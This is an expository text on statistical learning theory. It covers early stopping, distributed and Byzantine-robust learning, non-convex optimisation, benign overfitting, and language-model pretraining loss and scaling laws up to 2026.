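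The logistic risk can explode because of the scale of w alone, which doesn't affect the error rate. For some problems, however, the direction of w is also bad, which raises the error rate too. Wu and colleagues considered a sparse w* and inputs with on the order of n × log(n) independent directions, slightly more than the n data points. With high probability, every model that classifies the training data perfectly has an excess error rate of at least a constant times 1/sqrt(log(n)). Halving this bound from its value at 1,000 samples would take 10^12 samples. Early-stopped gradient descent needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks. Wu and colleagues cite other high-dimensional settings in which the maximum-margin solution, which fits the training data perfectly, predicts well.

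They also compared early stopping directly with a penalty of (λ/2)||w||². If λ = 1/(ηt), then for any convex, smooth empirical risk, the model after t steps and the penalised minimiser point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. The distance between them need not be small. For separable data, it shrinks to zero under a common condition on the points nearest the boundary, but in a counterexample with two data points it grows without limit.

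The stopping rule depends on w*, which nobody knows in advance, so Wu and colleagues describe their theorems as guarantees for an optimally tuned stopping time and not for a practical algorithm. In practice, learners hold back part of the data, measure the loss on it periodically during training, and keep the model that did best. Because the held-out points are independent of the saved models, picking the best of K saved models on those points is empirical risk minimisation over a finite class, and the bound for finite classes applies when the loss is the error rate. With 10,000 held-out points and 1,000 saved models, the chosen model's error rate is, with probability 95%, within 0.046 of that of the best saved model.

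## Samples spread over M machines

The algorithms described so far keep the whole sample on one machine, which Yang and colleagues call the centralised setting. The M in O(1/sqrt(MN)) is the number of machines when each holds N samples, and Yang and colleagues distinguish two settings of this kind. In distributed learning, each machine keeps its own samples and exchanges messages with a central server, which produces the final model. In decentralised learning, there is no server, and each machine keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges messages with its neighbours in a network until the copies agree, as a group of self-driving cars might. Some authors treat "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms, and others swap their meanings.

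The factor M appears because the empirical risk over all the samples is the average of the M local empirical risks:

R-hat(w) = (1/M) × [R-hat_1(w) + ... + R-hat_M(w)]

This average does not depend on which machine holds which sample. Its minimiser is the empirical minimiser for all n = MN samples, so if the samples are independent and come from one distribution, every earlier result applies with that n. Compared with one machine using its own N samples, cooperation reduces the error by a factor of sqrt(M) where the error falls as 1/sqrt(n), and by a factor of M where it falls as 1/n.

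The machines can get this benefit without moving their data. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a server can send out the current model, collect one gradient from each machine, average them and take a step. This produces the same models as gradient descent on the pooled data. But each step requires a round of communication in which every machine sends d numbers, so the 690 steps that gradient descent needed at a condition number of 100 require 690 rounds.

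Without a server, each machine averages its copy of the model with its neighbours' copies and then takes a gradient step on its own data. Yang and colleagues note that, with suitable weights, repeated averaging alone brings every copy to the average of the starting values.

### A least squares example

Suppose 20 machines hold 50 samples each, and the task is to fit a linear model with d = 10 parameters by least squares. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, the linear model is correct, and the noise has variance 1. The expected excess risk of the least squares solution on n samples is then exactly d/(n − d − 1).

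The risk is 10/989 = 0.0101 on the pooled sample of 1,000 and 10/39 = 0.256 on one machine's 50 samples. Pooling reduces the risk by a factor of 25, more than M = 20, because 50 samples are few for 10 parameters and at such small n the formula rises faster than 1/n as n decreases.

The machines can also cooperate with less communication. Each machine solves its own problem and sends its solution to the server once, and the server averages the 20 solutions. Least squares solutions are unbiased here, so averaging 20 independent ones divides the expected excess risk by 20, from 0.256 to 0.0128, which is within 27% of the pooled result. The next table shows other ways of splitting the same 1,000 samples.

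| Machines M | Samples each N | One machine alone | Average of local solutions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.053 | 0.0106 | 0.0101 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.256 | 0.0128 | 0.0101 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.11 | 0.0222 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 10 | infinite | infinite | 0.0101 |

In the last row, each machine has exactly as many samples as parameters. Its solution passes through all its points and is occasionally so far off that the expected error is infinite, even after averaging the solutions across machines.

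### One-shot averaging

In general the local solutions are biased, and averaging cannot remove a bias that all the machines share. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, proved that if the risk is smooth and curved around w*, the expected squared distance between the averaged solution and w* is of order

1/(MN) + 1/N²

Averaging reduces the first term, the variance, but not the second, which is the square of a bias of order 1/N. As long as there are fewer machines than samples per machine, the variance dominates and the rate is the same as for pooled data.

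For example, suppose the times between buses, in units of ten minutes, follow an exponential distribution with rate w* = 1. The negative log-likelihood is w × z − log w, so the empirical minimiser is one divided by the average time. With N = 10 its expected value is 10/9 = 1.11, because short averages raise the inverse more than long averages lower it. If 1,000 machines each send such an estimate, their average is typically off by 0.11, while the pooled estimate from the same 10,000 observations is off by about 0.01. The bias and the remaining random error are equal at 12.5 machines, close to the threshold M = N. Here the server could avoid the bias by collecting the machines' average times, averaging them and inverting once, but most losses don't allow this.

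Zhang and colleagues also found a way to correct the bias in one round. Each machine solves its problem twice, once on all its data and once on a random fraction r of them, and the server combines the two averages as

(w_1 − r × w_2) / (1 − r)

A bias proportional to 1/N is 1/r times as large on the smaller sample, so it cancels in the combination. With r = 0.5 in the bus example, the expected values are 1.111 and 1.25, and the combination gives 0.972, so the bias goes from 0.111 to −0.028. In general, the 1/N² in the bound becomes 1/N³, so the method keeps the pooled rate for up to about N² machines. In a test on predicting clicks on search advertisements, with 240 million samples and 740,000 inputs, the method did substantially better than plain averaging.

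The smoothness condition is necessary. In one example, half of the data points have the loss w² − w, and the other half have the loss w if w is positive and w² + w if it is not. The risk is w²/2 to the right of zero and w² to the left, so it is strongly convex with w* = 0, but its curvature jumps at the minimum. A random disturbance of the gradient therefore moves the empirical minimiser about twice as far to the right as an equal and opposite one moves it to the left. With N = 100, the local solutions have a typical error of 0.08 and a bias of about 0.02. Averaging over more machines does not remove this bias, which is of order 1/sqrt(N), like the error itself. Pooling the data of 10,000 machines would reduce the error to 0.0008.

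*On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning* (Rosenblatt and Nadler, 2015) shows that with d fixed and N growing, the ratio of the averaged solution's error to the pooled solution's error goes to 1, so averaging matches pooling in its constant as well as its rate. The averaged solution also has the same limiting distribution as w-hat. Its bias is M times that of the pooled solution, but this is a lower-order term. The machines don't need to solve their problems exactly, as long as the remaining gap in empirical risk shrinks faster than 1/N.

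When d grows in proportion to N, averaging no longer matches pooling. For least squares, if d/N approaches a constant κ below 1, the local excess risk approaches κ/(1 − κ) and the ratio of the averaged to the pooled excess risk approaches (1 − κ/M)/(1 − κ). An old rule of thumb is to have at least five observations per parameter, or κ ≤ 0.2. At κ = 0.2 with 20 machines, the ratio is 1.24, close to the 1.27 of the example above. At κ = 0.9 with many machines, it is about 10. For absolute loss with Laplace-distributed noise, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, the extra error at small κ is 1.83 times that of least squares. These results cover only linear models. In Rosenblatt and Nadler's simulations, averaging lost considerably more accuracy in logistic regression and nonlinear least squares.

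More communication can recover the lost accuracy, but the amount needed depends on the number of inputs, d. For least squares with 10 inputs, each machine can summarise its 50 samples in 65 numbers (55 inner products between input columns and 10 between inputs and answers), and the server can compute the exact pooled solution from these summaries in one round. With 740,000 inputs, each summary would have 274 billion numbers, while a solution or a gradient has 740,000. In problems of that size, the machines can either send their solutions in one round, which leaves some bias, or send gradients over many rounds, which removes it.

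### When the machines' data differ

So far every machine has sampled from the same distribution. Suppose instead that the 20 machines are at 20 bus depots, each with 50 recorded arrivals. The delays at each depot vary around that depot's mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the depots' means vary around the city-wide mean μ with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The average at one depot then has two independent sources of error, and its variance around μ is 0.5² + 1/50 = 0.27. The average over all the depots has variance 0.27/20 = 0.0135, so its typical error is 0.116. The formula 1/sqrt(MN) would give 0.032. These 1,000 arrivals estimate μ about as accurately as 74 independent ones would.

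Adding arrivals at each depot hardly reduces the error. With 5,000 at each, it is still 0.112, because the 20 depots' means are only a sample of 20. Spreading the same 1,000 arrivals over more depots reduces the error much more.

| Depots M | Arrivals each N | Error of the overall mean | 1/sqrt(MN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

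No other method can avoid this. If the delays and the depots' means are both normally distributed, the 20 depot averages contain all the information in the data about μ. They are 20 independent draws with variance 0.27, so estimating μ is the original bus problem with 20 observations. By a classical result, no estimator of a normal mean has a lower worst-case expected squared error than the sample average. The minimax error, meaning the lowest possible worst-case error, is therefore of order 1/sqrt(M) when the depots differ by a fixed amount.

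Whether the differences between depots matter depends on the goal. They add no error when estimating the average of these 20 particular depots' means, and the error is again 0.032. For predicting delays at each depot, the overall mean misses a typical depot's mean by 0.49, while the average of the depot's own 50 arrivals misses it by only 0.14. If the depots' means varied by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the overall mean would miss by only 0.058 and would be the better estimate. The two estimates are equally good when the spread between depots is 0.14, the error of a depot's own average. A mixture of the two does better than either, but with many depots the better of the two has at most twice the squared error of the best mixture.

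*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng, Long and Su, 2021) proves a similar but much more general result for smooth and strongly convex losses, where each client wants a good model for its own data. Federated averaging, which repeatedly averages locally trained models, is minimax optimal when the clients differ by less than a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the minimax optimal strategy is for each client to train alone.

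One-shot averaging can also fail when the machines' data come from different distributions, even with unlimited samples. Suppose one machine's risk is (w − 4)² and another's is 9(w − 6)², because its inputs are three times as large. The average of the two minimisers is 5, but the average risk is minimised at 5.8.

Fang and colleagues proved statistical rates for decentralised networks under attack, but only when every machine's data come from the same distribution. They left differing distributions to future work and pointed out that a theorem would first have to specify the target. It could be the plain average of the machines' risks, an average weighted by sample size, or one with the weights the algorithm happens to give each machine.

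### Corrupted machines

A server that averages gradients depends on every machine to send a correct one. If 19 machines send values of about 5 and an attacker makes the 20th send 705, the average rises to about 40. Researchers call a machine Byzantine if it may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attacker who knows the algorithm and the data. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem of 1982, in which loyal generals must agree on a plan although some of the other generals are traitors.

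An attack can do damage without a value as easy to spot as 705. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, divided MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, among 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. Logistic regression trained with averaged gradients had a test accuracy of 88.0% without the corruption and 76.8% with it. With the corruption, accuracy was 87.2% when the server instead took the median of the gradients in each coordinate, and 86.9% when it used a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

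For strongly convex risks, Yin and colleagues proved that if a fraction α of the machines is corrupted, the median brings the model to within a distance of order

α/sqrt(N) + 1/sqrt(MN) + 1/N

from w*, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d. The α/sqrt(N) is the effect of the corrupted machines. The averages of honest machines scatter by about 1/sqrt(N), so an attacker can hide false values anywhere within that range, and a fraction α of such values moves the median by about α times the range.

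The 1/N term comes from skewed data, for which the median of the local averages differs from the true mean. For example, with exponentially distributed times of mean 1, the median of an average of 50 such times is about 0.007 too low, and adding machines does not correct this. The trimmed mean has no 1/N term in its bound, but unlike the median, it requires gradients with lighter tails and an upper limit on α.

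| Machines M (N = 50) | α | Median | Trimmed mean | One honest machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.032 | 0.141 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.141 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.141 |

The table sets all constants to 1. In the last row, going from 20 to 2,000 machines reduces the error by much less than the factor of 10 that a 1/sqrt(MN) rate would give. Once α exceeds 1/sqrt(M), the corrupted machines contribute more error than the randomness of the sample.

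Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the first two terms, however much the machines communicate. To see why, suppose that the mean delay in the bus problem is either 5 or 5.039 minutes and that each machine is corrupted with probability 0.1. The averages of 50 arrivals on honest machines follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.141, and the two possible curves overlap in 89% of their area. An attacker can choose false reports that fill in the difference, so that the reports from all the machines together follow the same distribution in both cases. Even with a million machines, no algorithm could then distinguish 5 from 5.039, so any estimate must be off by about 0.02 in at least one case. The median does no worse than that when M is large, since false reports at one extreme move it by 0.02.

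No algorithm can therefore achieve the rate O(1/sqrt(MN)) if a fixed share α of the machines is corrupted and M grows while N stays fixed. The error levels off at about α/sqrt(N).

### Corrupted machines without a server

Decentralised networks are more fragile. If one corrupted machine keeps sending its neighbours the same value, plain averaging eventually brings the whole network to that value. If two corrupted machines keep sending different values, the honest machines never agree.

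Even the best defence cannot recover the exact empirical minimiser, because a corrupted machine can follow the algorithm perfectly on invented data. Its messages are then identical to those of an honest machine that really has such data. The right answer should include the data only if they are real, but an algorithm cannot give two different answers to the same messages. This limit also applies when there is a server. A decentralised network has the further problem that each machine receives messages only from its neighbours and has to choose for itself which values to discard.

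*ByRDiE* and *BRIDGE* do this with the trimmed mean. To tolerate up to b corrupted machines, each honest machine discards the b largest and b smallest values from its neighbours, averages the rest with its own value, and takes a step along its own gradient. Suppose b = 1, the honest neighbours send 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and the corrupted one sends 5.25. The machine discards 4.9 and 5.3 and keeps the false 5.25. But 5.25 lies between the honest values 4.9 and 5.3 and equals 0.125 × 4.9 + 0.875 × 5.3, so the result is still a weighted average of honest values.

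This screening requires that a group of at least b + 1 machines can still reach all the others after we delete the corrupted machines and any b further incoming links at each honest one. *ByRDiE* updates one parameter at a time, so one pass over a model with 7,840 parameters takes at least 7,840 exchanges across the network. *BRIDGE* updates all the parameters in each exchange. Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits on 20 machines, two of them corrupted. Ordinary decentralised gradient descent failed completely, while both algorithms did about as well as without the attack.

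The price of screening is that honest machines count unequally. When *ByRDiE* updates a parameter, it converges to the minimiser of

a_1 × R-hat_1 + a_2 × R-hat_2 + ...

where the sum is over the honest machines and the weights a_j add up to 1 but are unknown. If all the data come from one distribution, each local empirical risk has the same expected value R, so any such combination is still an estimate of R. This is how an algorithm that cannot find the empirical minimiser can still approach w*.

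Yang and Bajwa describe the resulting precision by an effective sample size, N_eff, which is the number of samples per machine, N, divided by the sum of the machines' squared weights. They give a rate of 1/sqrt(N_eff) for the excess risk. With 18 honest machines of 50 samples each, N_eff is 900 if the weights are equal, 189 if one machine has half the weight and the other 17 share the rest equally, and 50 if one machine has all the weight. The guarantee lies between the rate for one machine, 1/sqrt(N), and the rate for pooled data, 1/sqrt(MN), but nobody can tell in advance where in that range it will fall.

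Even this description is too optimistic when there are many machines, because it assumes that the weights don't depend on the data, and an attacker who sees the data can influence the weights. As an extreme case, suppose that the half of the machines with the highest average delays get equal weight and the others get none. With 20,000 machines and N = 50, N_eff is 500,000 and 1/sqrt(N_eff) is 0.0014. But the average of the upper half of a bell curve is 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so the bus learner's estimate is 0.113 too high and its excess risk is 0.013, however many machines there are.

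The theorem behind the rate allows for this. Let h be the number of honest machines and A the largest sum of squared weights. The theorem bounds the probability that the excess risk exceeds ε by

2 × exp( −4hNε² / (c_1² h A + ε²) + h log(c_2/ε) + d log(c_3/ε) )

where c_1, c_2 and c_3 do not depend on N. The term with h in front of a logarithm is the cost of covering all possible weights at once. With equal weights, A = 1/h, the bound becomes useful when ε² is above about (h + d)/(hN), up to constants and logarithms. For d = 1,000, going from one machine to 18 lowers the guaranteed ε by a factor of 4.2, which is nearly sqrt(18). For d = 10 the factor is only 2.7, and it never exceeds 3.3 even with unlimited machines. Yang and Bajwa hold the number of machines fixed, so the theorem and the lower bound of Yin and colleagues do not conflict. But its proof supports the full gain of sqrt(M) only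 when there are far fewer machines than parameters.

For *BRIDGE*, Yang and Bajwa proved in 2019 that with strongly convex losses the honest machines reach agreement and their common model converges to w* as N grows. That paper gives no explicit rate. *RESIST*, the 2025 algorithm of Fang and colleagues, handles attacks on the links between machines, which can change from one round to the next. A fixed set of corrupted machines is a special case. The algorithm filters messages several times between gradient steps and keeps the step size constant.

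For strongly convex losses, with high probability, the *RESIST* models approach w* geometrically until they are within a distance of order 1/sqrt(N) plus the step size. As in *ByRDiE*, the statistical part improves to 1/sqrt(MN) if the weights happen to be equal, and the failure probability includes a term for covering the weights.

The argument that the minimiser approaches w* fails when the machines' distributions differ, because unequal weights then change the target as well as the precision. If the depots' means range from 4 to 6 minutes, unknown weights can put the minimiser anywhere in that range, and more arrivals at each depot do not narrow it. For such data, Fang and colleagues guarantee only that the models reach a neighbourhood of the pooled empirical minimiser. This neighbourhood grows with the largest difference between the machines' gradients.

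## Losses that are not convex, and neural networks

The guarantees for gradient descent so far have assumed a convex loss, but the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their weights, gives a different parameter vector that makes the same predictions. If the loss were convex, it would be no higher at the midpoint between the two vectors, where the two neurons are identical, but it is usually higher there.

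Some of the theory survives. The covering argument needs a Lipschitz loss and no convexity, so with d fixed the risk of w-hat still approaches that of w*, at the slower worst-case rate of sqrt(d/n). What convexity did for the learner was to make w-hat findable. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let w lie between −2 and 2, and take the loss

w⁴/4 − w²/2 + (0.1 + z) × w

Since z averages zero, the statistical risk is w⁴/4 − w²/2 + 0.1w, which has two valleys. The deeper one has its minimum at w* = −1.05, and the other at 0.95, where the risk is 0.20 higher. With 100 samples, w-hat lies in the wrong valley about 16% of the time, and with 10,000 samples practically never, so empirical risk minimisation works. But gradient descent that starts from w = 1 converges to about 0.95, however many samples the learner has.

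### Near-stationary points

What gradient descent does find is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If the curvature of the empirical risk is at most β, a step of size 1/β lowers R-hat by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2β. The total decrease cannot exceed the starting gap, so among T steps there is one where

||gradient of R-hat||² ≤ 2β × (starting gap) / T

The gradient should also be small on new data. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen split the gradient of R at the learned model into the gradient of R-hat and the difference between the two gradients. Foster and colleagues (2018) bounded this difference for all models in the class at once, and Lei (2023) bounded it through the stability of the gradients. In the example with two valleys, the difference is the sample mean of z for every w. With 10,000 samples it is about 0.01, so the gradient of R is at most about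 0.01 wherever the gradient of R-hat is zero.

This guarantee holds at 0.95, at −1.05, and at 0.10, the top of the ridge between the valleys. A small gradient of the statistical risk means that small changes to the model will not help much, but it does not show how much better a distant model would be.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Some functions that aren't convex have no bad stationary points. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, requires a constant λ > 0 such that for every w

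(1/2) × ||gradient of R-hat at w||² ≥ λ × [R-hat(w) − R-hat(w-hat)]

A small gradient then implies a small gap to the minimum. Every strongly convex function satisfies the condition with the same λ, but some non-convex functions satisfy it too. For example, w² + 3 sin²(w) satisfies it with λ = 0.175. Its curvature ranges from −4 to 8, so it is not convex, but its only stationary point is the minimum at zero. The example with two valleys fails the condition because the left side is zero at 0.95 and the right side isn't.

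Combining the condition with the decrease per step shows that each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − λ/β, as in the strongly convex case. For w² + 3 sin²(w), cutting the gap by a factor of a thousand takes at most 316 steps. Fang and colleagues also prove geometric convergence for their attacked networks under the PL condition, but for general smooth losses they prove only slower, sublinear convergence.

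The condition can also hold when there are many minimisers. Suppose the sample is a single point and the empirical risk is (w_1 + w_2 − 1)². Every point on the line w_1 + w_2 = 1 is a minimiser, and the condition holds with λ = 4. This is why the condition became popular for networks with more parameters than data. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022) proved that a sufficiently wide network satisfies a version of it in a region around its random starting weights, so gradient descent can reach zero empirical risk even though the loss is not convex.

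In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved bounds on the risk on new data that cover every empirical minimiser of a smooth loss, provided the empirical risk satisfies the PL condition. The bounds do not require the statistical risk to be strongly convex or to satisfy the PL condition. At a fixed failure probability and with little noise, the excess risk is of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for the bus learner.

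The 1/n² rate is easiest to explain if we do assume the condition for R, because the excess risk is then at most the squared length of the gradient of R divided by 2λ. That gradient includes an error of order 1/n from the learner's dependence on its sample, and random scatter of order 1/sqrt(n) times the typical length of the gradients. When the best model has almost no loss, the gradients near it are almost zero, so the scatter becomes negligible and squaring the 1/n error gives 1/n². For n = 1,000, that is a millionth instead of the thousandth that 1/n would give.

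In linear regression, a bound proportional to 1/(λn) can cover all minimisers, even when there is a whole line of them, because it is useful only when they agree on almost all new inputs. The constant λ can't be larger than the smallest nonzero curvature of the empirical risk. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and one of them has a component that no combination of the others can reproduce. Moving w in the direction of that component changes the prediction for a single data point, so the curvature in that direction is at most 2/n, and so is λ. In a linear model that can fit any set of labels, every input is of this kind, so the bound is worthless. If λ stays well above 2/n, a new input will almost always be a combination of old ones, and all minimisers make the same prediction on such inputs.

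### Interpolation

Large networks can usually fit any labels on their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of training images with random ones, and standard image networks still fit them without error. A model that fits its training data perfectly is said to interpolate the data.

If the Bayes risk is positive, an interpolating model has an empirical risk of 0 and a statistical risk of at least the Bayes risk. The largest difference Δ between R-hat and R is then at least the Bayes risk for every n, so the bound 2Δ cannot show that the excess risk goes to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes uniform convergence bounds as loose for interpolating models, and this is the extreme case.

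A training risk of zero also doesn't guarantee a good model, as the convex examples of overfitting showed. In linear regression with more parameters than samples, we can take any interpolating w and add a vector orthogonal to all the training inputs. The predictions on the sample don't change, but the risk on new data can be as large as we like. So whether interpolation works depends on which interpolating model the algorithm returns. Gradient descent on squared loss, starting from zero, only adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so it ends at the interpolating w with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm solution.

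The excess risk of that solution can be computed exactly when the d inputs are independent standard normal variables and the answer is noise of variance 1, independent of the inputs. The Bayes optimal model then always predicts 0. The excess risk of least squares is d/(n − d − 1) when d is below n − 1, as before, and the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution is n/(d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1.

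| Parameters d (n = 1,000) | Training risk | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | infinite |
| 1,100 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.010 |

The error rises until the model can just fit the data and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. It falls here because the minimum-norm solution shrinks towards zero, which is the correct solution because the answers do not depend on these inputs. If they did, the solution would shrink the real effect too, to about n/d of its size.

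### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a minimum-norm solution can interpolate noisy data while its excess risk goes to zero. They call this benign overfitting.

Suppose a linear model is fitted to 1,000 samples with 10 strong inputs of variance 1, which determine the answer up to noise of variance 1, and 100,000 weak inputs of variance 0.0001, which have no effect on it. To fit the noise in the training answers, the minimum-norm solution gives the weak inputs weights with a total squared length of about 100. The weak inputs take unrelated values on a new data point, so these weights add an error with variance 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. Estimating the coefficients of the 10 strong inputs adds about 10/1,000 to the risk, as in ordinary least squares, and the solution shrinks those coefficients by about 1%.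 The model has 100,010 parameters and no training error, and its risk is about 1.02, compared with a Bayes risk of 1.

The general conditions concern the variances v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ ... of the inputs along their principal directions, the uncorrelated axes of the input distribution. For each k, add up the variances after the k-th and define

r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + ...) / v_{k+1}

q_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + ...)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + ...)

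Both measure how many directions the remaining variance is spread over, and for equal variances both are simply their number. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The noise then adds an excess risk of order

k*/n + n/q_{k*}

times the noise variance. Bartlett and colleagues proved this as a lower bound too, so there is no hope of doing better with the same solution. Overfitting is benign if both terms go to zero, and r_0/n as well, which keeps the shrinkage of the real effect small. In the example k* is 10, q is 100,000 and r_0 is 20, and the sum is 0.02.

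These conditions are demanding because they require a few strong directions and a great many weak ones, with little total variance in the weak ones. If the variances fall as 1/i², for example, r_k is about k, so k* grows in proportion to n and the harm from the noise does not vanish as n increases.

The evidence on benign overfitting in neural networks is mixed. Sakamoto and Sato (2025) proved that a network with a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model weigh the words of its input, can fit noisy labels and still classify new data well if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise. By contrast, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that in logistic regression every model that separated the training data could do worse than gradient descent stopped early. Mallinar and colleagues (2022) argued from experiments that deep networks are typically in between,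 with an excess risk that neither vanishes nor explodes, and called this tempered overfitting.

The nearest-neighbour classifier is a simple example of tempered overfitting. Suppose the true label depends smoothly on the input and a random tenth of all labels are wrong. The classifier has no training error. On a new point, it errs when either that point's label or its neighbour's label is wrong, but not both. With unlimited training data this happens 18% of the time, compared with a Bayes error of 10%.

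### What a language model minimises

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its loss is cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gives a probability to "chocolate" after the first three words, and to every other token in the same way. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A value of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half per token.

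The calculation for the spam filter carries over to many possible next tokens. If q is the true distribution of the next token given the text before it and p is the model's, then the expected loss is

(entropy of q) + (average of log(q/p) under q)

where the entropy is the average of −log q. The second part is never negative and is zero only if p = q. The Bayes optimal model is thus the true conditional distribution, and the Bayes risk is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains for a reader who knows everything about how people write.

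Nobody knows this entropy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, treats a predictor as equivalent to a compressor, since a token of probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits. A loss of 0.76 nats is 1.1 bits per token, and no compressor can average fewer bits than the entropy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown floor among the difficulties Pachocki himself names. The floor determines how much of the remaining gap a given drop in loss closes. If it were 0.3 nats, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about a quarter of the gap to the Bayes optimal model, and if it were 0.65, more than half.

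Cross-entropy is also unbounded, and becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a rare event that was missing from the sample and the event then occurs. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

### Scaling laws

Researchers have found that the loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computing effort, which gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in a paper known by the name of its language model, Chinchilla, fitted the formula

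loss = E + A/(parameters)^a + B/(tokens)^b

This looks like the decomposition of risk. E corresponds to the entropy, the second term to the approximation error, and the last to the error from having finite data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of data to exposure time, either of which can sharpen the image.

The fitted token exponent was 0.28, so doubling the data cuts the formula's last term, which depends on the number of tokens, by about 18%, compared with 29% at a rate of 1/sqrt(n). For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 1.93.

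A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and found that this fit matched them poorly. The fit was also inconsistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods for finding the best model size for a given amount of computing. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

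| | Hoffmann and colleagues | *Chinchilla Scaling* |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter exponent a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Token exponent b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Cut in the last term from doubling the data | 18% | 22% |
| Last term for Chinchilla | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Best model size grows as computing to the power | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The last row, b/(a + b), brings the formula into agreement with the other two methods, which had given about 0.5. The rest of the table shows why fitted exponents in general should be treated with caution. Only the total loss can be measured, and a fit with a higher floor leaves a smaller remainder, which must fall faster. The two fits differ by 0.04 in the loss they predict for Chinchilla, but by a factor of two in the estimated loss due to finite data.

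Researchers are still studying where the exponent comes from. According to the overview *scaling laws*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart (2026) derived a formula that predicts the data exponent from two statistics of the text, one of which is how fast the entropy of the next token falls as the context gets longer. According to the same overview, the lack of interaction between the parameter and data terms is probably only an approximation.

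### The pretraining record of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models (pretrained models without further training), starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out text from the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

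Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the factor is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

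A fixed scaling law with steadily growing computing power would give the opposite pattern. With the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, quadrupling the computing effort every year removes about 19% of the remaining gap each year, so a gap of 0.24 shrinks by 0.046 in the first year, 0.037 in the second and 0.030 in the third. Steady scaling alone therefore cannot explain the observed pattern. One possible, mundane explanation, argued in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and unused computing power within months. The flat stretch before the break fits this account, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

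The measurement may also have contributed. OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. The figures also may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer makes 5% fewer tokens out of the same text, the loss per token of a model that predicts the text equally well rises from 0.91 to 0.96.

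Kaplan (2026) published the corresponding curve for Anthropic in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss on this curve also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies' figures come from different data, so only the trends are comparable. I would put more weight on this curve than on any fit to the first.

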